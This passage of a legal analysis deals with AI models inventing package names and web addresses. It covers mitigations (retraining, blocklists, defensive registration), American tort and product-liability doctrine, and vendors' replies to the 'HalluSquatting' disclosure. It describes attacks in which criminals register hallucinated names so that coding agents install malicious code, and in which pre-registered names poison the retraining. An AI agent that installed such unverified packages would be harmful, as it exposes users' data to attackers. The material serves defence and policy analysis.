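Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, found a way to avoid most of this damage. Their program asks the model for code and the packages it needs, then checks each package name against a saved copy of PyPI's list. It divides the model's answer into real package names, invented names and all other text. Training then adjusts the model to lower this total:

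total = 1.00 × R + 1.25 × F + 1.00 × O

R falls as the model becomes more likely to write the real names. F falls as it becomes less likely than the original model to write the false ones. O falls as it becomes more likely to reproduce the other text. Including O stops the model's ordinary writing and code from drifting. Because each part of the answer affects only one term, the training can discourage a false name without discouraging the code around it.

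The program trains on the same answers several times before it collects new ones. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. Without this rewording, a model could learn to avoid errors only on the exact prompts it had seen. The error rate on new prompts was 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt, compared with more than 10% with none.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
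|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.23% | 2.56% | 66.98% | 68.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.40% | 73.17% |

The reduction was 88% for the smaller model and 78% for the larger one, which also lost some coding ability. The researchers chose 20 training prompts that produced many invented names and tested the method on 40 new rewordings of them, so it might work less well on unrelated requests. They tested it only on Python and could not afford to try it on a leading commercial model, so its cost at that scale is unknown.

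An attacker can corrupt this training by registering an invented name before it starts. The program then finds the name on PyPI's list, counts it as real and trains the model to recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues warn that nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. Churilov found that about 1% of invented names were registered within six months, which suggests that this would affect few names, but those few are the most likely to be dangerous. The developer should therefore check its copy of the list for suspicious packages, or use a copy made before the names became known.

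### Blocking known false names

A blocklist is simpler than retraining. A developer that hosts its own model can check each answer against the list and have the model generate a new answer if it finds a blocked name. But the model may replace one invented name with another, and each new release needs a new list. A legitimate project may also adopt a blocked name later.

A developer could most easily justify blocking the 23 or more package names that had hosted malware before Churilov's models suggested them. A public database records these malicious packages, so the developer wouldn't have to find the names by sampling and would have difficulty explaining to a jury why a model was still recommending them.

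Registries can also block names, which protects users of every model and people who copy a false name from old instructions. PyPI already prohibits some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name, but these rules left 41 of the Python names on Churilov's original list open to registration.

Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and found that outsiders could not exploit six of them. Four were in a part of the registry reserved for an organisation, one was already a published package, and npm held the last. The other 12 were open, and all are still on the corrected list.

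### Registering the names first

Defensive registration means registering a false name before an attacker does. It protects people no matter which model or document gave them the name, including users of open-weight models that the developer can no longer change. Registering a package is free, so the main work is finding the names and looking after them.

A short list of shared names achieves much more per registration than a long one. The following figures are based on Churilov's counts for all five models:

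| Group of invented names | Names | Times the models gave them | Average per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all five models, PyPI | 88 | 2,490 | 28 |
| Shared by all five, npm, reserved for an organisation | 4 | 148 | 37 |
| Shared by all five, npm, open when Socket reviewed them | 12 | 61 | 5 |
| Not shared by all five | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

Registering the 12 open npm names would cover only about 1% of the times the models gave an invented name. The Python names account for far more, but PyPI's rules already protect an unknown share of these names. Covering the remaining names would require registering 2,178 packages, most of which the models suggested only once or twice. Even then, different questions and new models would produce more names, and the 2024 study found more than 200,000.

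GitHub addresses are even less suited to a fixed list. For the ten recent projects that Spira and colleagues tested, the five most likely false addresses covered 24% to 84% of the models' wrong answers, depending on the project. Some of these addresses already belonged to someone. New projects become popular every day, so a defender would have to keep registering names.

Registry rules are another obstacle. PyPI's naming policy lets administrators remove an empty package that only reserves a name, and npm also prohibits squatting. DepScope's *161 verified AI package hallucinations across 8.5M indexed* advises package maintainers to register likely false variants of their package's name and mark them as deprecated. That may be reasonable for one or two variants, but a developer that registered hundreds of empty packages without the registry's agreement would violate these policies.

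Holding names also takes ongoing work. If the holder deletes a package or lets an account lapse, the name may become available again. An attacker who broke into the account would control every name registered to it. If a placeholder package is empty, installation appears to succeed and the programmer may not notice the mistake. The placeholder should instead fail to install and show a message that explains the error.

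Even a harmless placeholder can mislead other safeguards. Once the name is on the registry's list, an existence check accepts it, PackMonitor can allow the model to write it, and the retraining method can teach the model to recommend it. A registry can avoid this by blocking the name instead of publishing a package under it. Unlike a developer, the registry has no account to lose and needs no exception from its own rules. It would be best for developers to find the names, since they can sample their models at little expense, and for registries to block them. Developers could reasonably pay for the work, because the names come from their products.

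Companies have defensively registered misspellings of their own web addresses for decades. A .com address usually costs $10–20 a year for as long as the owner keeps it. Since 1999, an international dispute procedure has let trademark owners recover confusingly similar addresses that others registered in bad faith. A bank can use that procedure against a forged login page, but an AI developer usually can't, because it doesn't own the trademark.

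Software companies have occasionally bought a domain name because their own product sent people to it. Early Microsoft software for office networks used "corp" as an example of an internal network name, and many companies kept it. Their laptops could then send private data to corp.com when employees worked outside the office. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2020 that a test had found more than 375,000 computers doing this. The address was worth buying because so many machines depended on it, and Microsoft bought it that year from an owner who had been asking $1.7 million.

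In the login case, the developer would instead have to buy many cheap domain names. Netcraft's tests produced a little less than one false address per brand. If that rate held for all of the roughly 9,000 American banks and credit unions, the addresses would cost perhaps $135,000 a year at $15 each, and fraudsters or unrelated businesses would already own some of them. Checking answers against the regulators' directories would protect more people, because it doesn't depend on guessing which false address the model will give.

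There is little sign that anyone systematically reserves or blocks names because models invent them. PyPI blocks some of these names, but only through its general rules on package names. The one reservation that Churilov found and Eriksen's registration of react-codeshift were isolated cases. ClawHub told Spira and colleagues in May 2026 that it was considering reserving high-risk names. No AI developer has announced that it registers the names its own model invents.

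### What other companies do

A developer could argue that it was careful because it did as much as its competitors. American courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. Learned Hand also decided the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, which would have let its crew hear the storm warnings and take shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand found the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

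Like those radio receivers, sampling a model is cheap, available and aimed at a known danger. So a developer that took no precautions at all would not be excused just because developers don't register false names. But the radio's benefit was easier to prove, because other tugs had heard the warnings and reached shelter. Nobody has yet shown how many thefts a list of invented names would prevent.

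The companies' replies to Spira and colleagues suggest why a custom has been slow to form. GitHub answered that it expects people to be able to create projects under available names, and that the risk came from models and agents. Anthropic said that its security programme excluded hallucinations and that other companies had made the agents. OpenAI and Cursor also treated the reports as outside their reward programmes. Google passed the report it received to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. A company that refuses to pay a reward may still fix the problem, but these replies would help a plaintiff prove that the companies knew about it.

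Industry custom may be more useful against tool makers than against developers, since the coding tools differed much more than the models did. With four of the six models tested, Cursor CLI usually searched first and gave false addresses for recent projects 1.5–8% of the time. Gemini CLI searched in about 16% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were false. A retailer whose agent installed packages without checking them could point to tools that already did better.

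### When a partial fix is enough

None of these precautions stops every attack, and the law of negligence doesn't require perfection. A developer that has taken some precautions is careless only if it skipped another that was worth its cost.

Suppose the developer in the installation case had sampled its model thoroughly and blocked 500 recurring names, but the attacker used one that the model produced only once in 100,000 answers. Finding that name would have required far more sampling for very little benefit, so the developer would probably have taken reasonable care. The developer's position is weaker in the case itself, because the model often invents the name the attacker used.

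A partial fix is harder to defend if the company could cheaply have extended it. A tool that searches when a user says "clone" but not when the user asks for the command has an obvious gap that its maker could find by trying a few phrasings. A blocklist that covers answers in a chat window but not commands an agent runs has an equally obvious gap.

Developers might worry that improving a safeguard after an attack would look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 reduces that risk, since plaintiffs can't use later repairs to prove negligence. Plaintiffs can still use the repairs for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible if the developer denies it.

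## Whether a wrong model output is a product defect in American law

A victim who can't prove that the developer was careless might bring a product liability claim instead. The retailer's customers and the consumer in the login case would have to show that the agent or chatbot is a product, that giving out a false name is a defect, and, hardest for both, that product liability covers losses like theirs.

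### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute devotes a separate volume of the Restatement (Third) to products. Section 2 of that volume describes three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing.** The product differs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
- **Design.** A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
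- **Warning.** Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

An invented package name is probably not a manufacturing defect. Everyone who uses a release gets the same model, and the false name results from how the developer trained it, not from a flaw in one copy. A plaintiff could argue that each answer is a separate item and that a false one departs from what the developer intended, but courts are unlikely to accept this because it would make developers strictly liable for nearly every mistake.

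Most courts judge designs by a risk-utility test. The jury compares the product with the alternative design the plaintiff proposes, weighing the harm the alternative would prevent against its cost and any loss of usefulness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the risk-utility tests for design and warning defects are quite close to negligence, so a plaintiff who switches to product liability still has to prove much of what a negligence claim requires.

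Switching to product liability can still help plaintiffs in two ways. In California, once the plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help the retailer's customers, since the developer has the data about its own model. Product liability also covers every business in the chain of distribution, so the tool maker could be liable for a defect in the developer's model even if the tool maker had no way of finding it. Some states, however, protect sellers who didn't make the product.

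### Misuse and warnings after the sale

Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on kitchen chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair that collapses under someone standing on it may be defective.

In the running cases, a criminal commits the misuse and the users do nothing unusual. The closest precedent may be *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, a federal case from 1988. A woman in New York had died after taking a Tylenol capsule that someone had laced with cyanide. The manufacturer could foresee this, because a series of poisonings had killed seven people in 1982. But it had since sealed the package in three ways, and the judge rejected the claim that the packaging was defective, since no package can keep out every determined tamperer. A developer could make the same argument if it had searched for its model's recurring false names and blocked them, but not if it had done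 nothing.

Under section 10, a seller must warn customers about a danger even after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This duty applies only if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk to people or property, it can identify those at risk and assume they are unaware of the danger, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk justifies the cost of warning them.

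Suppose a researcher tells a developer that an attacker has registered a package name the developer's model often invents. If the developer keeps records of the model's answers, it can find the users who received that name and email them. A retailer that reads the email can then remove the package. If the developer published the model's weights, it may not know who is running the model.

### Whether a model is a product

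The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, but also includes things distributed and used in a similar way, such as electricity. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that courts have typically treated software as a service. Some recent decisions have treated it as a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed.

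How the model reaches its users may also matter. The retailer received a program from the tool maker, which looks like a product, while the consumer got an answer from a website, which looks more like a service. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that gives its weights away with no commercial motive has almost certainly not distributed them commercially, so product liability would not apply to it. The developer could still be liable for negligence.

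### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading decision on chatbots concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, among others.

On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, deciding only that the allegations, if true, would support a lawsuit. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the user's inability to exclude indecent content.

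Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, someone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty if they can control that risk. Sayidali explains in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that the defendants did not have to foresee the exact chain of events.

The claim against Google is relevant to the installation case, where one company's model runs inside another's product. A component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in building it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Conway thought Google would not be liable if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and computing infrastructure fitted to the app's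 needs. A developer that sells every tool maker the same access to its model has participated much less, so the retailer's customers would do better to argue that the model itself is defective.

No appeals court reviewed these rulings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the agreement was part of a settlement "in principle" of several families' lawsuits. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had warned that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope. *Garcia* can help a plaintiff survive a motion to dismiss,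 but other courts don't have to follow it.

Conway's distinction between the app and its content favours the retailer's customers over the consumer. The customers can complain that the agent runs unknown code without checking it, which is a feature of the product, while the consumer's complaint is about a false sentence, which is content. The consumer could instead complain that the chatbot doesn't check bank addresses, but a plaintiff could describe almost any wrong answer as a missing check, and a judge might still treat the complaint as one about content.

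### Lawsuits from 2026

Most of the recent lawsuits against OpenAI concern users who harmed themselves. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination involve deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still pursuing their claims there in December. In a procedural ruling in April, a federal judge refused to pause a related lawsuit while the state case went on, Courthouse News reported.

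Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations in these suits resemble earlier ones against Meta.

In other cases a user allegedly harmed somebody else. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. A developer would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about a false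 name it could have discovered by sampling its own model.

Two lawsuits over medical advice are closer to the login case, because the plaintiffs blame false or dangerous answers. A pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed the schedule she used to reduce her medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). But both cases involve bodily harm, and no outsider exploited the answers in either one.

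The closest ruling on fraud by outsiders is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026, which concerned advertising content made with Meta's own AI tools. But the fraudsters in that case didn't predict a model's mistake and prepare to exploit users who relied on it.

### A repeated false name as a design defect

Brown Political Review, a student journal, suggests that plaintiffs could treat a hallucination as a sign of defective design. For a name that a model keeps inventing, the argument has four premises:

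1. The agent or chatbot is a product, and its design produces the false name.
2. The developer could foresee that the name would recur and that an attacker might register it.
3. A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the loss.
4. Without that alternative, the product is not reasonably safe.

Foreseeability is the best supported of these. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, go further and argue that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk because part of the mechanism is deterministic. In their simulation, a model drafting a legal brief takes six correct steps before inventing a court case, and they can calculate when the switch happens. However, they reduced the model to a single simplified component and chose its numbers by hand, so the simulation doesn't predict when a real model will fail. Spracklen's and Churilov's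 studies, which repeatedly sampled real models, are much better evidence.

A developer's best reply to the first premise is that its model supplies information, and false information isn't a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

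But the same opinion distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. The judges likened a chart to a compass because pilots use both as technical tools. They added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product.

The agent in the installation case fits that description well because it turned the false name into a command and ran it. The chatbot is harder to classify. The consumer followed the address as mechanically as a pilot follows a chart, but a chatbot that answers questions on many subjects also resembles an encyclopedia. I expect courts to disagree about how to classify it.

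Developers can also argue that they never promised accuracy. That would defeat a claim for breach of warranty, but a design can be defective even if its maker promised nothing. Disclaimers matter more in states where the test is whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, because a consumer who has read that a chatbot makes mistakes expects some. But few people would expect a chatbot to answer a request for a bank's login page with a link to a phishing site.

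The plaintiffs can answer the remaining objection, that no safer design is as useful, by proposing changes that would not make the product much less useful. The retailer's customers could propose that the agent pause before installing a new and little-used package, and the consumer could propose a check against the regulators' directories of banks. Both changes are less drastic than limiting the model to long-established packages, which would make it safer but worse at its job. The customers would still have to prove that their alternative would have stopped this attacker, who registered the name weeks in advance.

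### Speech protection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awarded by courts. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

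FIRE's objection is strong for a chatbot that discusses politics or tells stories. It is weaker for the installation case, where the agent's command made a computer fetch and run a file, and no person read the command. The login case is closer to ordinary speech, since the chatbot answered a question in words. But the Constitution doesn't protect every false statement of fact from liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court let states hold publishers liable for defaming private individuals, provided the publisher was at fault. By analogy, the consumer's negligence claim would be easier to defend against FIRE's objection than a strict liability claim, because negligence requires fault.

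### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create.

Section 230 does not seem to protect a developer when its model invents a name, because nobody else provided that name. An article in Daily Journal argues that the defense should fail whenever the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 against Garcia, according to an interview in Fortune (2025).

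*Bouck* supports the same view, because the court let claims proceed on the theory that Meta's generative tools could make the company a creator of unlawful advertising. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter conclude that, if other courts agree, Section 230 may no longer shield platforms from liability for what these tools produce. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling is not binding and that the court made no findings of fact. By contrast, Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a lawsuit over third-party scam apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

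On the other side, the law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Reason, has suggested that courts might treat a model and its user as co-creators. That makes sense when a user coaxes a model into writing something illegal, but less sense here, because neither the programmer nor the consumer supplied the false name.

The defense would be stronger if the model took the name from another source instead of making it up. Perplexity linked to a forged Wells Fargo page that a fraudster had already built, and an agent might copy a false package name from a public file. In those situations, the developer or tool maker could argue that it only passed on someone else's information. The agent's log or the chatbot's search records would matter here, as well as for causation, because they could show where the name or link came from.

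Relying on both defenses can be awkward, because a developer that describes an answer as its own expression weakens its claim that someone else provided it. Crowell & Moring warns in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that features that generate new content could lose both protections. The firm infers this from a ruling on social media feeds that is under appeal and did not address Section 230, so the warning is a prediction.

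### The economic loss rule

Product liability covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the defective product. Courts generally leave other financial losses to contract law, where buyers and sellers can agree in advance who bears them. Courts also worry that one mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people. For example, California's highest court held in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property.

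The retailer has the best chance of avoiding this rule. If the attacker's code had wiped the retailer's servers, the retailer could claim property damage, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property. In the installation case, the code only copied the data, so the retailer's investigation costs and lost sales look purely economic.

Some courts have allowed negligence claims for losses like those of the retailer's customers. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue a medical centre after hackers stole their data and filed false tax returns in their names. The court reasoned that the employer's duty to protect the data did not come from a contract. Because the medical centre had collected and stored the data itself, this precedent would help the customers more against the retailer than against a developer that never held their data.

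The consumer in the login case faces the greatest difficulty. The fraudster moved money out of an account but caused no bodily injury or property damage. In most states, a product liability claim would fail for that reason alone, even if a court agreed that the chatbot is a product, that the false address is a design defect, and that neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 applies.

The rule against recovering purely economic loss may also block a negligence claim. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes an exception for information carelessly supplied in business, but it might not cover a consumer looking for a login page. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That would include a chatbot that stole a consumer's savings itself, but perhaps not one that gave a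 wrong address, which looks more like careless advice.

The consumer might do better with other claims. Many states' consumer protection laws allow people to recover money lost to deceptive business practices, and Conway let Garcia's claim under Florida's law proceed. The consumer would have to show that the developer misled its customers, for instance by advertising the chatbot as a reliable way to find official websites. Federal rules also often require a bank to refund transfers that a thief made with a stolen password, if the customer reports them in time. The bank would then bear the loss, and it would face the same economic loss rule if it sued the developer.

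### Whether "AI can make mistakes" is an adequate warning

Developers can cite *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a general warning helped the defendant. A radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, the court found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations showed it wasn't negligent.

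That reasoning is hard to apply to the running cases. The journalist had not believed the answer, so the falsehood did little damage. Defamation also depends on how a reader would understand a statement, whereas a product warning has to help people avoid a danger. A notice under every answer does little to help either the consumer or the programmer avoid one.

Sellers generally don't have to warn about obvious risks, and most people already know that chatbots make mistakes. But a developer may know about a far less obvious risk, for example that its model often gives one particular false web address for a bank and that a fraudster now controls that address. An adequate warning would name the address, or at least appear beside any bank's web address and tell the consumer to compare it with the one on their bank card.

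The consumer would also have to show that a better warning would have changed the outcome. Many courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, which Ramakrishnan describes as a way to get a case to a jury on fairly weak evidence. But in Florida, a plaintiff who never read the existing warning can lose on causation. A developer could use that rule against a consumer who didn't read a warning in the small print, though less easily if the consumer's complaint is that the warning should have been more prominent.

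Under the Restatement, a manufacturer that could reasonably have adopted a safer design cannot rely on a warning instead if the warning would leave a significant risk. A developer that knows a specific address is dangerous can simply stop its chatbot from giving out that address.

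## What the law on software vulnerabilities requires

Software companies routinely take reports from researchers about flaws that outsiders might exploit, release fixes and tell users to install them. Developers of language models mostly don't do this for names their models invent, which they treat as wrong answers. Whether they may legally do so depends on which country's law applies and what counts as a vulnerability under it.

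### How companies handle vulnerabilities

A bug is an error that makes software behave in an unintended way, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Musser (2025) uses a common test, under which a bug is a vulnerability if exploiting it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data on a computer. For example, a database has a bug if unusual input makes it show an error message, and that bug is also a vulnerability if the input makes the database reveal or erase its records.

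Researchers who find a vulnerability usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publish. This is called coordinated disclosure. Many makers run bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports that fall within published rules. A flaw that becomes public often gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a numbered entry in a public catalogue. The record describes the flaw and lists the affected products and versions, so that companies can check whether they are running an affected version.

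These routines can take a lot of work even if no attacker appears. In 2021 a researcher found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging tool that ran on as many as 93% of cloud servers. According to Musser, one American federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it.

A CVE record for each name that Churilov's models invented would be of little use, since the next model release would invent different ones. A record for a coding agent that installs packages without checking them would be more useful, because the tool maker can fix the agent and users can see from the version number whether they have the fix.

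### Whether a predictable hallucination is a vulnerability

Musser explains that there is no inherent technical difference between vulnerabilities and other bugs. Many bugs become vulnerabilities only in certain settings, or after someone discovers how to exploit them, and a vulnerability does no harm until someone exploits it. Likewise, a package name invented by an AI model is almost harmless until an attacker registers it.

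The main argument against calling it a vulnerability is that exploiting a vulnerability usually means getting past a security barrier, such as a password check. An attacker who registers an available name doesn't get past any barrier. Musser has the same doubt about a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because someone put tape on it. The car plainly has a bug, but it is unclear whether it has a vulnerability.

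A barrier can't be essential to a vulnerability, though. If a company ships software with the fixed password "admin", an intruder who types it gets in exactly as the software allows, and Musser still counts the password as a vulnerability.

The term fits the coding agent better than the model, because the agent has permission to run code on the retailer's machine and lets a stranger use that permission. The term is harder to apply to the login case, because the chatbot exposes no data on anyone's computer. The consumer types the password into the fraudster's page, as in ordinary phishing.

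The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines a vulnerability more broadly, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and doesn't mention a barrier. The act takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier regulation, and that definition includes events that could harm a system's users as well as the system itself. Read literally, the act's definition of a vulnerability could include even the false bank address.

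Woods (2025) analysed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no established policy, and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. The policies most consistently accepted reports about access to data, authorisation and the copying of models. They most often excluded hallucination and jailbreaking.

### How companies answered the HalluSquatting researchers

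The researchers behind *Beware of Agentic Botnets* call their attack on coding tools and personal assistants "HalluSquatting", and they reported it to the companies concerned before publishing. Spira and colleagues reproduce the answers, all from 2026:

| Company | Date | Answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk in GitHub, since nobody bypasses its controls | Out of scope |
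| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or other safeguards | Promised review |
| Cursor | 23 March | Programme excludes requests to run untrusted instructions | Out of scope |
| Google | 22 April | Product team will decide whether a fix is needed | Promised review |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Programme excludes the content of model responses | Out of scope |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | The person who installs a skill has chosen to trust it | Out of scope |
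| Anthropic | 7 May | Programme excludes hallucinations; write to the model bug bounty team | Referral |
| xAI | 7 May | Model issues belong with the safety team | Referral |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Accepts that there is a risk and is evaluating several measures | Promised review |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | The attack stays inside the agent's isolated environment | Out of scope |

The two referrals had led to little by the time the paper appeared. Anthropic's model bug bounty team had not replied, and xAI's safety team had sent what looks like a standard message that it was processing reports about the exploitation of advanced models.

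OpenAI's exclusion has an exception for outputs that directly and verifiably affect the security of a service the programme covers. A false name that made OpenAI's own coding agent run hostile code might qualify for this exception, but the researchers tested OpenAI's models inside other companies' tools.

Some of the reasons are weaker than others. Cursor compared the attack to a user asking its tool to copy an untrusted project. But the users in these tests asked for a well-known project, and the tool fetched a different one. OpenClaw's answer has the same problem, because someone who asks for one skill and gets another has not chosen to trust the second. OpenClaw also repeated the barrier argument, saying that such an attack doesn't deserve a CVE record unless it also bypasses a control such as a login or an approval step.

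NanoClaw's reply is more persuasive, at least for an agent that holds nothing valuable. NanoClaw keeps each agent away from the rest of the machine in case an attacker takes over the agent. But the company accepts that the attacker could then steal any data the agent can reach, which would include the customers' data in the installation case.

ClawHub gave the most detailed answer. It wrote that registering a false name isn't enough for an attack, because it scans new skills and blocks malicious ones. Besides reserving risky names, it was considering checking new skills for names similar to existing ones and requiring assistants to look up a skill's details before installing it. Spira and colleagues doubt that scanning is enough, citing research in which simple techniques defeated such scanners and a study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

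Several companies, including GitHub, Anthropic and to some extent ClawHub, attributed the problem to somebody else. Each has a point, since the attack needs a model, an agent and a place to register the name. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody fixes the error.

The rules of a bounty programme determine what a company will pay researchers for, not what it legally owes its users. A company may exclude hallucinations only because it would otherwise have to pay for thousands of reports. A refusal also does not prove that the company did nothing. *Cursor 0day*, by the security firm Mindgard, describes a dispute over a different flaw. Cursor's bounty programme first closed Mindgard's report as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne, which handled the reports, reopened it and reproduced the problem. Mindgard has an interest in the story, but its account shows that a first refusal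 may not be final.

The replies are limited evidence of what the companies knew. The researchers reported invented addresses and skills, not the package name that the retailer's agent installed. A plaintiff could use a reply to show that the company knew of the general risk, but would still need other proof that sampling would have revealed the name.

Cursor has also taken a broader position that looks more like a legal defense. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, the company told the news site Dark Reading that it works under a "shared responsibility model", in which customers assess the risk of every project they open. That is reasonable when the customer picks the project, but much less so when the tool does.

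### Why software makers seldom pay for insecure products

Even when everyone agrees that a flaw is a vulnerability, American software makers rarely compensate the victims. One reason is the licence that users must accept before running the program. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, explains how makers use the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of sales rules that the states have adopted, to shift the risk to their customers. A typical licence disclaims any promise that the software is fit for its purpose and limits what the customer can recover. According to Musser, courts usually enforce these terms even when the customer could not negotiate them.

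Makers are also careful about what they promise. Scott found no reported decision that clearly held that a software maker had broken an express warranty. *Improving Cybersecurity By Applying Consumer Protection Laws to Software*, from NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, says successful claims are rare because licence terms are strict. It adds that a software maker may have to pay for a plane crash caused by faulty code, but almost never pays for a cyberattack that interrupts international trade.

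Early plaintiffs lost for other reasons too. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused a business customer's request to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice". Proving a defect can be as hard as finding a legal basis for the claim. In *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems* (2012), parents blamed the software in a baby monitor for their child's death. South Carolina's highest court accepted that faulty software could be a design defect, but the parents lost because their experts' evidence was inadequate.

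The parents in *Graves* sued over a death. Victims who lose only data or money also face the economic loss rule, and Musser concludes that software makers are nearly immune from their claims.

The consumer may have given up part of the claim, probably having accepted the chatbot's terms of use. The retailer's customers never agreed to any licence terms, so a disclaimer doesn't bar their claims.

### Negligent enablement of cybercrime

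In 2005 Rustad and Koenig proposed a way around these obstacles in *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime*. They argued that software companies had used one-sided licenses to pass the cost of insecure code on to users, and that contract law gave users no adequate remedy. Under the new tort, a company would pay if its defective software made it easier for criminals to exploit known vulnerabilities. The company could not use the criminal's act as a defense, because that act would be part of the claim.

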